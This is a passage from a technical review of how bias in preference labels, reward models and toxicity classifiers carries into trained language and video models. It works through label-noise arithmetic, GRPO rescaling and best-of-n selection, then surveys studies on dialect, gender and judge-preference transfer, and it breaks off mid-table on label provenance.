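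In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models, 24 of which had published RewardBench scores. One test gives a model a short context and two possible continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. Models with higher benchmark scores were more likely to avoid stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was negative (−0.37) but not significant.

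Models built on the same base language model tend to have similar benchmark scores and similar biases, which may explain the encouraging correlations between the two for race and religion. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared only models from the same family, those correlations disappeared. The choice of base model therefore seems to matter more for bias than a high benchmark score.

An overall bias score can be misleading too. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the most downloaded reward models, looks almost perfectly neutral across all 2,123 pairs, but only because its biases cancel out.

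| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Share in which the model preferred the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

Of the 16 models in the study built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred the continuation with a gender stereotype, and none significantly preferred the alternative.

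Different tests of the same bias can also give different results. When only the pronoun changed in sentences about people in various occupations, the reward model ArmoRM showed almost no preference between "he" and "she". But when it had to choose between continuations, it preferred the one that fit a gender stereotype in 67% of pairs, the highest share among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in detail.

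Rewording the prompt can even reverse a result. InternLM2-7B seemed so biased against stereotypes that it scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, it scored the relevant sentence higher about 87% of the time. The same instruction turned its overall preference for anti-stereotypical continuations, which had been the strongest among the five models, into a slight preference for stereotypical ones. A developer who audits a reward model with one prompt format and labels training data with another could therefore be wrong about the direction of its bias.

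## How an error in the labels changes what a model learns

A scorer's overall error rate is a poor predictor of the damage its errors will do. If 15% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, training may barely change a policy's preferences or may reverse one of them, depending on which labels are wrong. The examples below use invented numbers to show how this happens.

### Random errors weaken a preference

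Suppose people would choose reply A over reply B 80% of the time, and 10% of the labels flip at random. Reply A then wins 74% of the labels:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

In general, if p is the true share and ε is the proportion of labels that flip:

recorded share = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5)

As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, the better reply still wins most comparisons, but by a smaller margin. If 10% of labels flip at random, a reply that should win 80% of comparisons wins 74%, and the reward gap between the two replies under the Bradley–Terry model falls from 1.39 to 1.05. The gap shrinks most when the preference is clear. A true share of 99% becomes 89%, which cuts the gap from 4.6 to 2.1, so a reward model fitted to these labels understates how much better an obviously better reply is.

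More preference pairs can make up for randomly flipped labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyzed a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate, ε. Their bound on the policy's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. To keep the same bound, a developer would need about 1.6 times as many pairs with 10% of labels flipped as with none, and 25 times as many with 40% flipped.

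*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies ordinary DPO and related methods after a limited number of training steps. If the model's internal representations clearly separate examples that call for different answers, the model can rank new pairs almost perfectly given enough data, even when close to half the training labels are flipped. It needs far more data when the examples are less separated. The guarantee doesn't cover how much higher the model ranks the better reply.

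Randomly flipping preference labels can do considerable harm in practice. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs after flipping some of the labels. They used a reward model to compare its responses with those of a model trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean the flips did no harm. The model trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of comparisons with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20%, and 34.5% with 30%.

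### Errors against one kind of reply can reverse a preference

Now suppose that a reply in a dialect should win 60% of its comparisons with standard English replies. A biased scorer flips a quarter of the pairs that the dialect reply should win and none of the others:

0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45

The dialect reply now loses most of its comparisons, although only 15% of the labels are wrong. The table compares this error with flipping 15% of the labels at random. The last two columns show how often the ideal policy would write the dialect reply if the starting model wrote each kind of reply half the time. One column uses a β of 0.5, as Liu and colleagues did for LLM-jp-4, and the other uses 0.1, which is a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

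| Label errors | Labels won by the dialect reply | Ideal policy, β = 0.5 | Ideal policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 15%, at random | 57% | 64% | 94% |
| 15%, all against the dialect reply | 45% | 40% | 12% |

Collecting more labels from the biased scorer would only make the 45% estimate more precise. Adding a few human labels does not help much either, as Xia and colleagues point out for AI labels in general. If 10% of the labels came from people and matched the true preference, the dialect reply would still win only 46.5% of the time. Even a tie would require human labels on a third of the pairs.

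Close preferences are the easiest to reverse. If the dialect reply should win 60% of comparisons, the scorer has to flip just over a sixth of those wins to reverse the preference, compared with more than three eighths if the reply should win 80%.

An average error rate can also hide a group of pairs whose labels are wrong more often than right. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats the chance that a label is flipped as dependent on the pair. At 50%, the label carries no information, and above 50%, the opposite label is more likely to be correct.

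Luo and colleagues represent a preference as an arrow whose direction reflects the relative importance of different features and whose length reflects the strength of the preference. With unlimited data and symmetrically distributed features, random label flips shorten the arrow without turning it, whereas systematic flips, which depend on a feature, can turn it. In an extreme case, the flipped pairs are exactly those on which people's preferences and the scorer's rule disagree, so the labels match the scorer's rule on every pair and people's preferences can't be recovered from them.

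In simulations that flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, the learned direction was off by an average of 22 degrees when the flips were random and 34 degrees when they depended on the features, compared with about 9 degrees when the labels were correct. Random flips also changed the direction because the datasets were finite. Adjusting for the overall flip rate reduced the total error in both cases but left the angles almost unchanged.

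A single label is also weak evidence that a flip occurred. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, a label for B might be a scorer's mistake or an accurate record of the minority's preference. Luo and colleagues show that if flipped and correct labels were equally likely beforehand, even a test given the true 80% preference rate would be wrong 20% of the time about whether the label had flipped.

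One kind of reply can win most of its comparisons with another and still get a lower average reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how a preference for agreeing with the user passes from labels to a policy, and its results also apply to other features. The difference in average reward between two kinds of reply comes only from pairs with one of each, and its direction depends on the average log-odds of winning. If a dialect reply beats nine standard English replies 55% of the time each, but beats a tenth only 10% of the time, it wins 50.5% of comparisons overall. But the fitted reward gap is 0.2 in each of the nine close comparisons and 2.2 in the tenth, so the standard English replies have a slightly higher average reward. A scorer that is usually fair to a dialect but occasionally mistakes a phrase for serious abuse could have the same effect.

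### When one group's texts have more wrong labels

The scorer itself learned from labels, which may be wrong more often for some groups than for others. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) shows that a classifier trained on such labels can look fair when it is not.

Suppose annotators wrongly mark 20% of harmless AAE texts as toxic but only 5% of harmless standard English texts. A classifier trained on these labels flags 90% of the texts marked toxic and 10% of the texts marked non-toxic in both groups. Judged by the labels, it treats the groups equally. Its true false positive rates are different:

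AAE: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26%

Standard English: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14%

The 12-point difference equals the gap between the annotators' error rates (15 points) multiplied by the gap between the classifier's two flag rates (80 points). A classifier that reproduced the labels better would therefore be less fair. If it flagged 99% and 1% instead of 90% and 10%, the difference would be 14.7 points. The calculation assumes that the classifier responds only to what the annotators marked, so that it flags a harmless text marked toxic as often as a truly toxic one.

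When annotation error rates are the same for both groups, equalizing a classifier's rates on the flawed labels also equalizes its rates on the correct labels. When the error rates differ, forcing the classifier's rates to be equal can do harm. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the women's labels in a standard dataset, then required the classifier to find the same share of positive cases among women and men. Accuracy fell from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men, whose labels had not been changed.

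### Optimization can turn a small penalty into a large change

The size of the change in behavior also depends on how strongly training pursues the reward. Take two replies that are identical in quality, one of them in a dialect. The toxicity scorer gives the dialect reply a score that is too high by δ. If toxicity has weight w in the total, the dialect reply's reward is too low by wδ. The ideal policy weights each reply by exp(reward/β), so the error multiplies the odds of the dialect reply by:

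exp(−wδ / β)

With w = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the reward is too low by 0.15. The table shows what happens to policies that start out writing the dialect reply 50% or 90% of the time.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 43% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 18% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% | 31% |

Halving β squares the multiplier. The scorer's mistake is the same in every row, so a developer who measured only that mistake could not tell whether the dialect would become slightly less common or nearly disappear.

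For weak optimization, Shapira and colleagues derive a simple approximation. If p is the starting share of replies with some feature, then:

change in share ≈ p(1 − p) × (difference in average reward) / β

At a β of 0.5 and a starting share of 50%, this approximation predicts a drop of 7.5 percentage points, close to the exact 7.4. At a β of 0.1, it predicts 37.5 points, while the exact drop is 32. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model uses the feature about half the time. If the model almost never writes in a dialect, even a heavily biased scorer can lower that dialect's share only slightly.

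With stronger optimization, a few extreme scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose half of a model's replies are formal and half are casual. Every formal reply gets a reward of 0.50. Of the casual replies, 95% get 0.45, and a quirk in the scorer gives the other 5% a reward of 1.00. Casual replies have the lower average, about 0.48, and at a β of 0.5 their share stays at almost exactly 50%. At a β of 0.1, it rises to 89%, and the overrated replies grow from 2.5% of the starting model's output to 82% of the trained policy's.

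### Rescaling can enlarge minor differences

Yang and colleagues divided each attribute's scores by their standard deviation. If the scores for an attribute hardly vary, this turns tiny differences into large ones.

Among replies to laundry questions, toxicity scores might have a standard deviation of only 0.02, while helpfulness scores have one of 0.20. Suppose a dialect reply is better than its competitor by 0.20 on helpfulness, but the toxicity scorer wrongly rates it 0.04 more toxic. With weights of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.3 for the absence of toxicity, its lead is:

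Before rescaling: 0.4 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.068

After rescaling: 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 2.0 = −0.20

The more helpful reply now loses because of a toxicity difference that no reader would notice.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, rescales the rewards for each prompt separately. It samples several replies, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the results by the rewards' standard deviation. If four replies have rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the last one gets −1.73 and the others get 0.58 each. If the last reward were 0.10, the results would be the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two replies, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

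Scoring errors therefore have a large influence when a prompt's replies are equally good. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, all else being equal, the minimum noise in a prompt's training update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples this minimum.

Experiments on removing the division have had mixed results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when the rewards came from a noisy reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free. *GDPO* (2026) tested the same change for training with several rewards and found no improvement.

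*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes another problem, which arises when several rewards are added together before being divided by their standard deviation. If two rewards tend to move in opposite directions, their sum may hardly vary, and the division then amplifies whatever noise is left. Suppose one reply scores 0.80 for humor and 0.20 for helpfulness, and another scores 0.20 and 0.81. The totals are 1.00 and 1.01, but subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns them into −1 and +1. This could easily happen with scorers like those of Lee and colleagues, which usually ranked replies in opposite orders for humor and helpfulness.

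*GDPO* rescales each reward separately before adding them, which prevents this cancellation. But it also gives equal influence to attributes that vary slightly and attributes that vary a lot. If every reply to a prompt is harmless and the toxicity scores differ only because of dialect, separate rescaling enlarges the dialect penalty.

### Picking the best reply also picks scoring errors

A reply can have the highest score because it is the best or because the scorer overrated it. The more replies a developer samples, the more likely it is that at least one is badly overrated. If a scorer gives 1% of replies an undeserved top score, the chance of getting at least one such reply is 4% with four samples, 47% with 64, and 87% with 200. The overrated reply is then chosen or ties for first place.

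Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled between 5 and 200 replies per prompt and built DPO pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Sampling more replies generally didn't improve the trained models and often made them worse. With 200 replies, they got better results when the rejected reply scored about two standard deviations below the average instead of the lowest. When the chosen reply scored two standard deviations above the average, this change raised one Llama model's win rate by about three percentage points, to 48.2%.

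Scoring errors at the extremes could explain these results, but Xiao and colleagues did not test that. They suspect overfitting, because pairing the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. Using the highest-scoring reply as the preferred one also worked well when they picked the rejected reply carefully, which suggests that overrated replies were not the main problem.

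Small gaps also have a drawback. When both replies came from the upper part of the range, the same model's win rate was only 34.6%. Requiring a minimum gap is a sensible way to limit noise, because a small random error is unlikely to reverse a large difference, but it doesn't protect against a large bias and may even increase the share of pairs that the bias affects.

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each with four replies that all deserve an 8. In 50 of the prompts, one reply is in a dialect. The judge gives that reply a 6 and every other reply an 8. Under the LLM-jp-4 rules, which require a top score above 6 and a gap of at least 2, only those 50 prompts produce pairs, and the dialect reply is the rejected one every time. The scoring error affects only 5% of the prompts but all of the resulting pairs.

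### When errors in several attributes cancel

In a weighted sum, the error in a reply's total is the weighted sum of the errors in its attribute scores. Independent random errors partly cancel. If three scorers each have a weight of one-third and make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.30, the error in the total has a standard deviation of about 0.17.

Biases cancel only if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the toxicity scorer effectively underrates a dialect reply's harmlessness by 0.5, the helpfulness scorer underrates it by 0.2, and the humor scorer mistakes its casual tone for a joke and overrates it by 0.3. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the error in the total is:

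−0.15 − 0.08 + 0.09 = −0.14

At a β of 0.1, this lowers the dialect reply's share from 50% to 20%. If the humor scorer underrated the reply by 0.3 instead, the errors would add up to −0.32 and the share would fall to 4%.

Whether the biases cancel depends on how the attributes are weighted. A developer who dropped humor and weighted the other two attributes equally would get an error of −0.35 and a share of 3% with the same scorers. Biases are also more likely to add when the scorers share an origin. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that reward models built on the same base model tended to have similar biases, and a single LLM judge that scores every attribute may have the same bias on each.

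In Rewards-in-Context, which keeps the scores separate, errors cannot cancel in this way.

### Where real training departs from the formulas

The formula for the ideal policy assumes that training reaches the optimum. With the β of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues used, a 60% preference would make the ideal policy favor one reply by about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one. They trained for only two passes over the data, and real training usually stops far short of such odds. Shapira and colleagues also assume that the reward model learned from unlimited data and could represent any pattern of rewards.

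The formula for a fixed penalty assumes that δ stays the same. As the policy changes, it may write text unlike the text the scorer learned from, and the scorer's errors may grow. The calculated change could then be too small.

Converting scores into preference pairs can also discard the size of an error. Suppose the toxicity score of a dialect reply is too high by only 0.01. In a weighted reward with w = 0.3 and β = 0.1, this error lowers the dialect reply's share from 50% to 49%. If a program instead turns the scores into pairs, the dialect reply loses every comparison with an otherwise equal reply, just as it would if the error were 0.5. The best-fitting reward gap for such one-sided labels is infinite, so the effect depends on when training stops and what the policy learns from other pairs.

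Finally, the examples treat each kind of reply as a separate option, but a language model uses the same parameters for all its text. A policy that learns to avoid "his ass" might replace the swear word and keep the rest of the AAE grammar, or it might stop writing in AAE altogether. The formulas give the same penalty in both cases and cannot predict which will happen.

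## Experiments that follow label bias into trained models

A complete test of how label bias spreads would measure the bias in the labels, the scorer and the trained model, then repeat the training with only the labels changed. Most studies do part of this, and the most complete one trained a video generator rather than a chatbot.

### Detoxifying GPT-2

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to make the language model GPT-2 less toxic. All four relied on Civil Comments, a public set of online comments that people had labeled for toxicity. In datasets like this, comments that are written in African American English (AAE) or contain words such as "gay" are labeled toxic too often because of annotation and sampling bias.

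- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trains GPT-2 further on comments labeled nontoxic.
- Plug and play language models (PPLM) use a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal state as it writes.
- GeDi combines GPT-2's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the labeled comments.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a toxicity classifier scores lowest.

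Only DAPT changes GPT-2's parameters. The other three methods change its output as it generates text, so they show how a scorer's bias can reach the user but not what a policy learns from biased rewards.

The main measure was perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens (words or parts of words). If detoxification raises the perplexity of harmless AAE text, the model has become less likely to write such text and may also be worse at understanding it.

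PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on nontoxic tweets in standard English and 4.3-fold on nontoxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. GPT-2's perplexity on AAE tweets was about three times its perplexity on standard English versions of them when GeDi's detoxification strength was set to zero, and almost 400 times under strong detoxification.

Perplexity does not directly measure the quality of generated text, so Xu and colleagues also ran a human evaluation. They gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and crowdworkers compared each detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2. The detoxified continuations were less toxic, but all except DAPT's were less fluent, and more than 80% of annotators found GeDi's less relevant to the topic. Quality dropped further on every measure when the openings were in AAE. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for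 relevance only half as often after AAE openings as after standard English ones. GPT-2's existing weakness with AAE cannot fully explain this difference, since the original GPT-2 was the comparison for both dialects.

Part of the damage came from domain shift, because the models were trained on comments but tested on tweets. This is probably why perplexity rose even on harmless standard English tweets. Comparing the two dialects removes the part of the effect that all tweets share. But if AAE was rarer in the comments than standard English, training on even perfectly labeled comments could have made GPT-2 worse at modeling AAE. Xu and colleagues showed that detoxification hurt AAE more than standard English, but they did not repeat it with corrected labels, so the role of label bias is an inference.

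### Filtering training data with a toxicity classifier

For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text, then trained others on the same text after removing documents that Perspective scored as toxic. The strictest cutoff, a score of 0.05, left 22% of the documents.

The researchers measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Filtering increased the loss on all kinds of text, but more on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, with a loss of 3.41 for both, whereas the filtered models were worse on text about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward.

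This result comes close to tracing bias from the classifier to the trained model, because Perspective also gave the AAE tweets higher toxicity scores. Two other explanations remain possible. The filtered datasets were much smaller, which could have caused overfitting, although Welbl and colleagues saw no signs of it. Any large cut to the data may also affect a rare dialect more, and AAE made up only about 0.07% of documents in the original web text.

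The study also shows that evaluating a model with the same classifier used in its training can give misleading results. The researchers had the most strictly filtered model generate 25 continuations for each of a set of AAE and white-aligned tweets. The classifier scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the AAE tweets and 14% of the white-aligned ones, but human raters found similar, very low toxicity in both dialects. On a broader set of prompts, 30.2% of this model's continuations that still scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Most of the highest-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models were false positives, according to the raters.

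A small difference in loss does not prove that a model is fair. Welbl and colleagues show that if a filter on a model's output keeps any given text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by at most:

−ln(ε) / n

If a filter discarded nine out of ten texts about women and nothing else, a model trained on the rest would write about women far less often. Yet perplexity, the usual measure, would rise by at most about 2% on a 100-token text about a woman, which is a rise in loss of 0.023 per token.

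### From preference data to generated videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) follows bias from human preference data, through reward models trained on that data, to a video generator tuned with those reward models. The preference data came from people choosing the better of two images for a caption. For each activity, such as baking or fishing, the researchers looked at pairs with a man in one image and a woman in the other.

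To measure the reward models' preferences, the researchers generated images of men and women doing the same activities. Each reward model scored the images against a caption that did not mention gender. The researchers then tuned the same video generator with each reward model and counted the men and women in its videos. The table shows the share of men in the videos, calculated from the researchers' gender scores.

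| Reward model | Human preference data | Reward gap (men minus women, in standard deviations) | Men in the tuned model's videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | HPDv2: men preferred for 18 of 26 activities | +0.60 | 96% |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic: women preferred for 11 of 18 activities | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | Unreleased | −0.10 | 61% |

All three reward models started from CLIP, which matches images with text and had a gap of −0.07. Training on HPDv2, where people more often preferred images of men, produced a reward model that strongly favored men, and the video generator tuned with it showed even more men. The two reward models that slightly favored women made the videos more balanced.

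The direction of the bias carried into the tuned models more reliably than its size. PickScore's gap was barely different from CLIP's, yet tuning with PickScore lowered the share of men by 21 percentage points. HPSv2.0 had a much larger gap but could raise the share of men by only a few points, because 90% of the people were already men. HPSv2.1 did not always have the same effect. Another released video model, tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other reward models, showed more men than its starting model (92% against 88%).

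The pattern for ethnicity was different. Annotators preferred White people most often, at 43% in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, although this could partly reflect how often White people appeared in the images. All three reward models were less biased toward White people than CLIP was. About 89% of people in the videos were White before tuning, compared with 87% after tuning with HPSv2.0, 88% with PickScore and 93% with HPSv2.1.

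These percentages are converted from the paper's ethnicity scores. Cai and colleagues report that HPSv2.1 reduced the overrepresentation of White people, whose score fell even though their share rose. This happened because the scores appear to compare each group's share with an equal split among only the groups that appeared in that model's videos, and only two groups appeared after tuning with HPSv2.1, compared with four before.

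Cai and colleagues also changed the preference data deliberately, which is the best evidence that labels caused the gender shifts. They built 2.94 million image pairs, each with a man in one image and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same activity in the other. They always marked the man as preferred in one version of the dataset and the woman in the other. Both versions also included ordinary pairs from HPDv2.

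The reward model trained on the first version had a gap of +1.53, and the one trained on the second had a gap of −0.74. After tuning with the first reward model, 98% of the people in the videos were men, compared with 65% after tuning with the second. Both versions used the same images, so reversing the labels caused the difference. Men remained the majority even when the labels always favored women, which shows that the starting model still mattered.

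Real labels are much less one-sided than these, and the original labels came from people rather than classifiers. Vision-language models, which interpret images and text, identified the gender and ethnicity of people in the videos and helped identify them in the preference data. Their judgments on 400 videos correlated with human judgments at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity, so the gender results are more reliable. The training method also differs from those used for chatbots, because it adjusts the generator to raise the reward on individual video frames. The experiment shows that bias can pass from labels to a generator's output, but its percentages can't be used to predict how far a text model would shift.

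### Comparing chat models before and after alignment

Developers sometimes release the intermediate versions of a chat model, so researchers can see when a bias appears. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) examines such versions of four chat models built on Llama 2 or Mistral. GPT-4 provided the preference labels for three of the four models.

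The test used transcripts of a guessing game among speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. One player described a secret word without using certain other words, and the language model had to guess it. Before alignment, the base models guessed correctly about 5% to 8% of the time in every dialect. After alignment, one version of Mistral improved by 29.3 percentage points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1.

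Most of this gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Preference training, which came later, changed much less. It significantly improved Zephyr's performance on American English but made no significant difference to Starling's. Biased preference labels therefore cannot explain most of the gap. The fine-tuning examples, many of which other models wrote, may explain more of it.

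Starling also provides a clear case of a scorer's bias not spreading. Ryan and colleagues compared the scores that Starling's reward model gave to different answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which one has the best flag. The resulting ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the chat model trained with this reward model did not adopt the ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral.

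Ryan and colleagues suggest that few of the training prompts were requests for opinions about countries. If so, the reward model's bias could rarely have affected the rewards. Developers who audit a scorer should therefore also check how often the training prompts bring out the biases they find.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) examined prejudice against speakers of African American English (AAE). The researchers gave language models a tweet in AAE or standard English and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. They called these associations covert because the prompts did not mention race. They measured overt stereotypes separately by naming African Americans in the prompt.

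To study the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with such feedback. They rated the adjectives most strongly associated with each group from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt: African Americans named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert: AAE text only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes became much more positive, but the change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues correctly describe human feedback as widening the gap between the two, though the gap widened because the overt stereotypes improved. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback, and Hofmann and colleagues did not vary the labels.

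More recent chat models still predict AAE less well than standard English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the perplexity of six open-weight models was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high on AAE as on standard English. These ratios are much closer to GPT-2's ratio of about 3 before detoxification than to the 400 after strong detoxification, although the tweets and models differ from those of Xu and colleagues. The scarcity of AAE in pretraining data could explain these ratios even if the preference labels were unbiased.

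### Retraining on different preference data

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) avoided some of the problems of comparing released models by doing the training themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other methods on the human preferences in HH-RLHF, and also tried a Mistral model, longer training and two other preference datasets. They measured the models' covert associations with AAE using Hofmann and colleagues' method.

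Llama 3 initially associated both very positive and very negative traits with AAE and more neutral traits with standard English. None of the training methods substantially changed this pattern. Mistral had a different pattern, which changed even less.

The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to translate 74,806 HH-RLHF samples into AAE. On texts with matched meanings, training on the translated data shifted the average association score toward AAE by 0.16, compared with 0.18 for the original data. More exposure to AAE did not increase the shift on this test, and the overall pattern of associations remained.

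This experiment did not test biased labels, because translating the responses changed their dialect but not which one people preferred. The training data also had little to do with attitudes toward dialect. Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model, and they note that full training might have a larger effect. A policy could also change its answering style but keep the same associations between dialect and personality. The null result is evidence that ordinary preference training does not remove covert prejudice, but not that biased labels have no effect on policies.

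### Changing only the labeler

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of labels is to keep the responses fixed and change who or what labels them. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares the original labels with random ones and with labels from a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Four people judged responses from models trained on these labels.

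With DPO, models trained on probe labels lost to those trained on the original labels in 61% of comparisons for one model and 65% for another, and won 22% and 21%. The same paper reports that probe labels beat both alternatives under IPO, another preference-training method. The human evaluation covered only 250 response pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Changing the labeler can clearly affect quality, and the effect depends on the training method, but the evaluation did not test for bias against any group.

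Two 2026 studies tested whether a judge's own preference can reach the policy, using favorite animals as a harmless example. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), one copy of the language model Qwen 2.5 7B wrote sequences of numbers. Another copy, prompted to love cats, lions or pandas, acted as the judge. For each set of five sequences, the researchers chose the one whose probability rose most when this prompt replaced a neutral one, and rejected the one whose probability rose least.

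After training on these pairs, the policy was asked to pick its favorite animal from a list. Training generally made it pick the judge's animal more often, although no response in the training data mentioned animals. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels made it pick that animal less often. Both versions used the same number sequences, so the reversal is strong evidence that the labels were responsible. The effect varied by animal and was weakest for pandas.

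*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a setting closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. It used GRPO to train two small models (1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters) to write lists of invented words or numbers. Each training run was paired with another that had the same starting model and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. The reward was the judge's whole score, even though only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' effect depended on the animal.

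The judge's preference transferred to the policy in 17 of 46 valid settings, after a correction for the number of tests. When the words were invented, each judge tended to favor strings that shared letters with the name of its animal. The transfer disappeared when the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores.

The effects were small. On Kim and Choi's scale, a transfer of 0.035 means that the relative probability of the two animals' names differs by about 7% between the twin runs. In many settings with detectable transfer, the policy still named the same animals. The researchers found no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. They then tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these preferences did appear in the policy's answers.

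These experiments reveal a form of label bias that people would not catch by reading the responses, since a preference for cats is not visible in a list of numbers. Ordinary label bias may spread more easily because the favored feature, such as standard English spelling, is visible in the text, but the animal experiments do not test this prediction. Using a judge from another model family may not protect against ordinary bias, because models from different families can share a preference for longer answers or standard English.

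### What one experiment has shown for a modern chat model

The table shows which parts of the chain each study tested. "Only labels changed" means the researchers compared training runs that differed only in the labels or the judge's scores.

| Study | Trained model | Bias measured in the scorer | Only labels changed | Change measured in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 | No | No | Yes, for DAPT |
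| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4-billion-parameter text model | Yes, for dialect | No | Yes |
| Cai and colleagues | Video generator | Yes | Yes, for gender | Yes |
| Ryan and colleagues | Released chat models | Yes, for countries | No | Yes |
| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Barnhart and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and Mistral | No | No | Yes |
| Magistrali and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | Researchers added it | Yes | Yes |
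| Kim and Choi | Small Llama and Qwen models | Researchers added it | Yes | Yes |

For modern chat models, these experiments show at most the last part of the chain, that changing a judge's preference can change the preference of the model it trains. The preferences were artificial, the models were small, and the effects were often weak. None of the studies traces a bias that arose naturally in human annotations through a humor or toxicity classifier to a modern chat model's replies.

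Existing methods would be enough for such an experiment. A developer could train one toxicity classifier on ordinary annotations and another on the same texts after AAE speakers had relabeled them. Both classifiers would score the same responses, and the developer would train two copies of a chat model on the resulting preference pairs. The developer would then prompt both copies in both dialects to test whether they differ in how well they understand AAE, how often they write it and how they treat its speakers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) uses a similar design with human labelers, training separate models on toxicity ratings from different demographic groups. It relies on GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models' toxicity, so a test for dialect bias would also need AAE speakers to judge the replies.

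## Tracing where a label came from

To trace a bias from annotators to a trained model, a researcher needs to know how each label was produced, which is called its provenance. Public preference datasets often record little about a label's provenance, beyond marking one response "chosen" and the other "rejected".

### What a complete record contains

Suppose a toxicity scorer gave the laundry reply ending "drink the damn white" a score of 0.70, and a developer wants to know why. The table shows a complete record for that label, with invented entries. For each entry, it also gives a question that would be hard to answer without it.

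| Field | Entry | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer and version | ToxScore 2.1 | Did an update change the score? |
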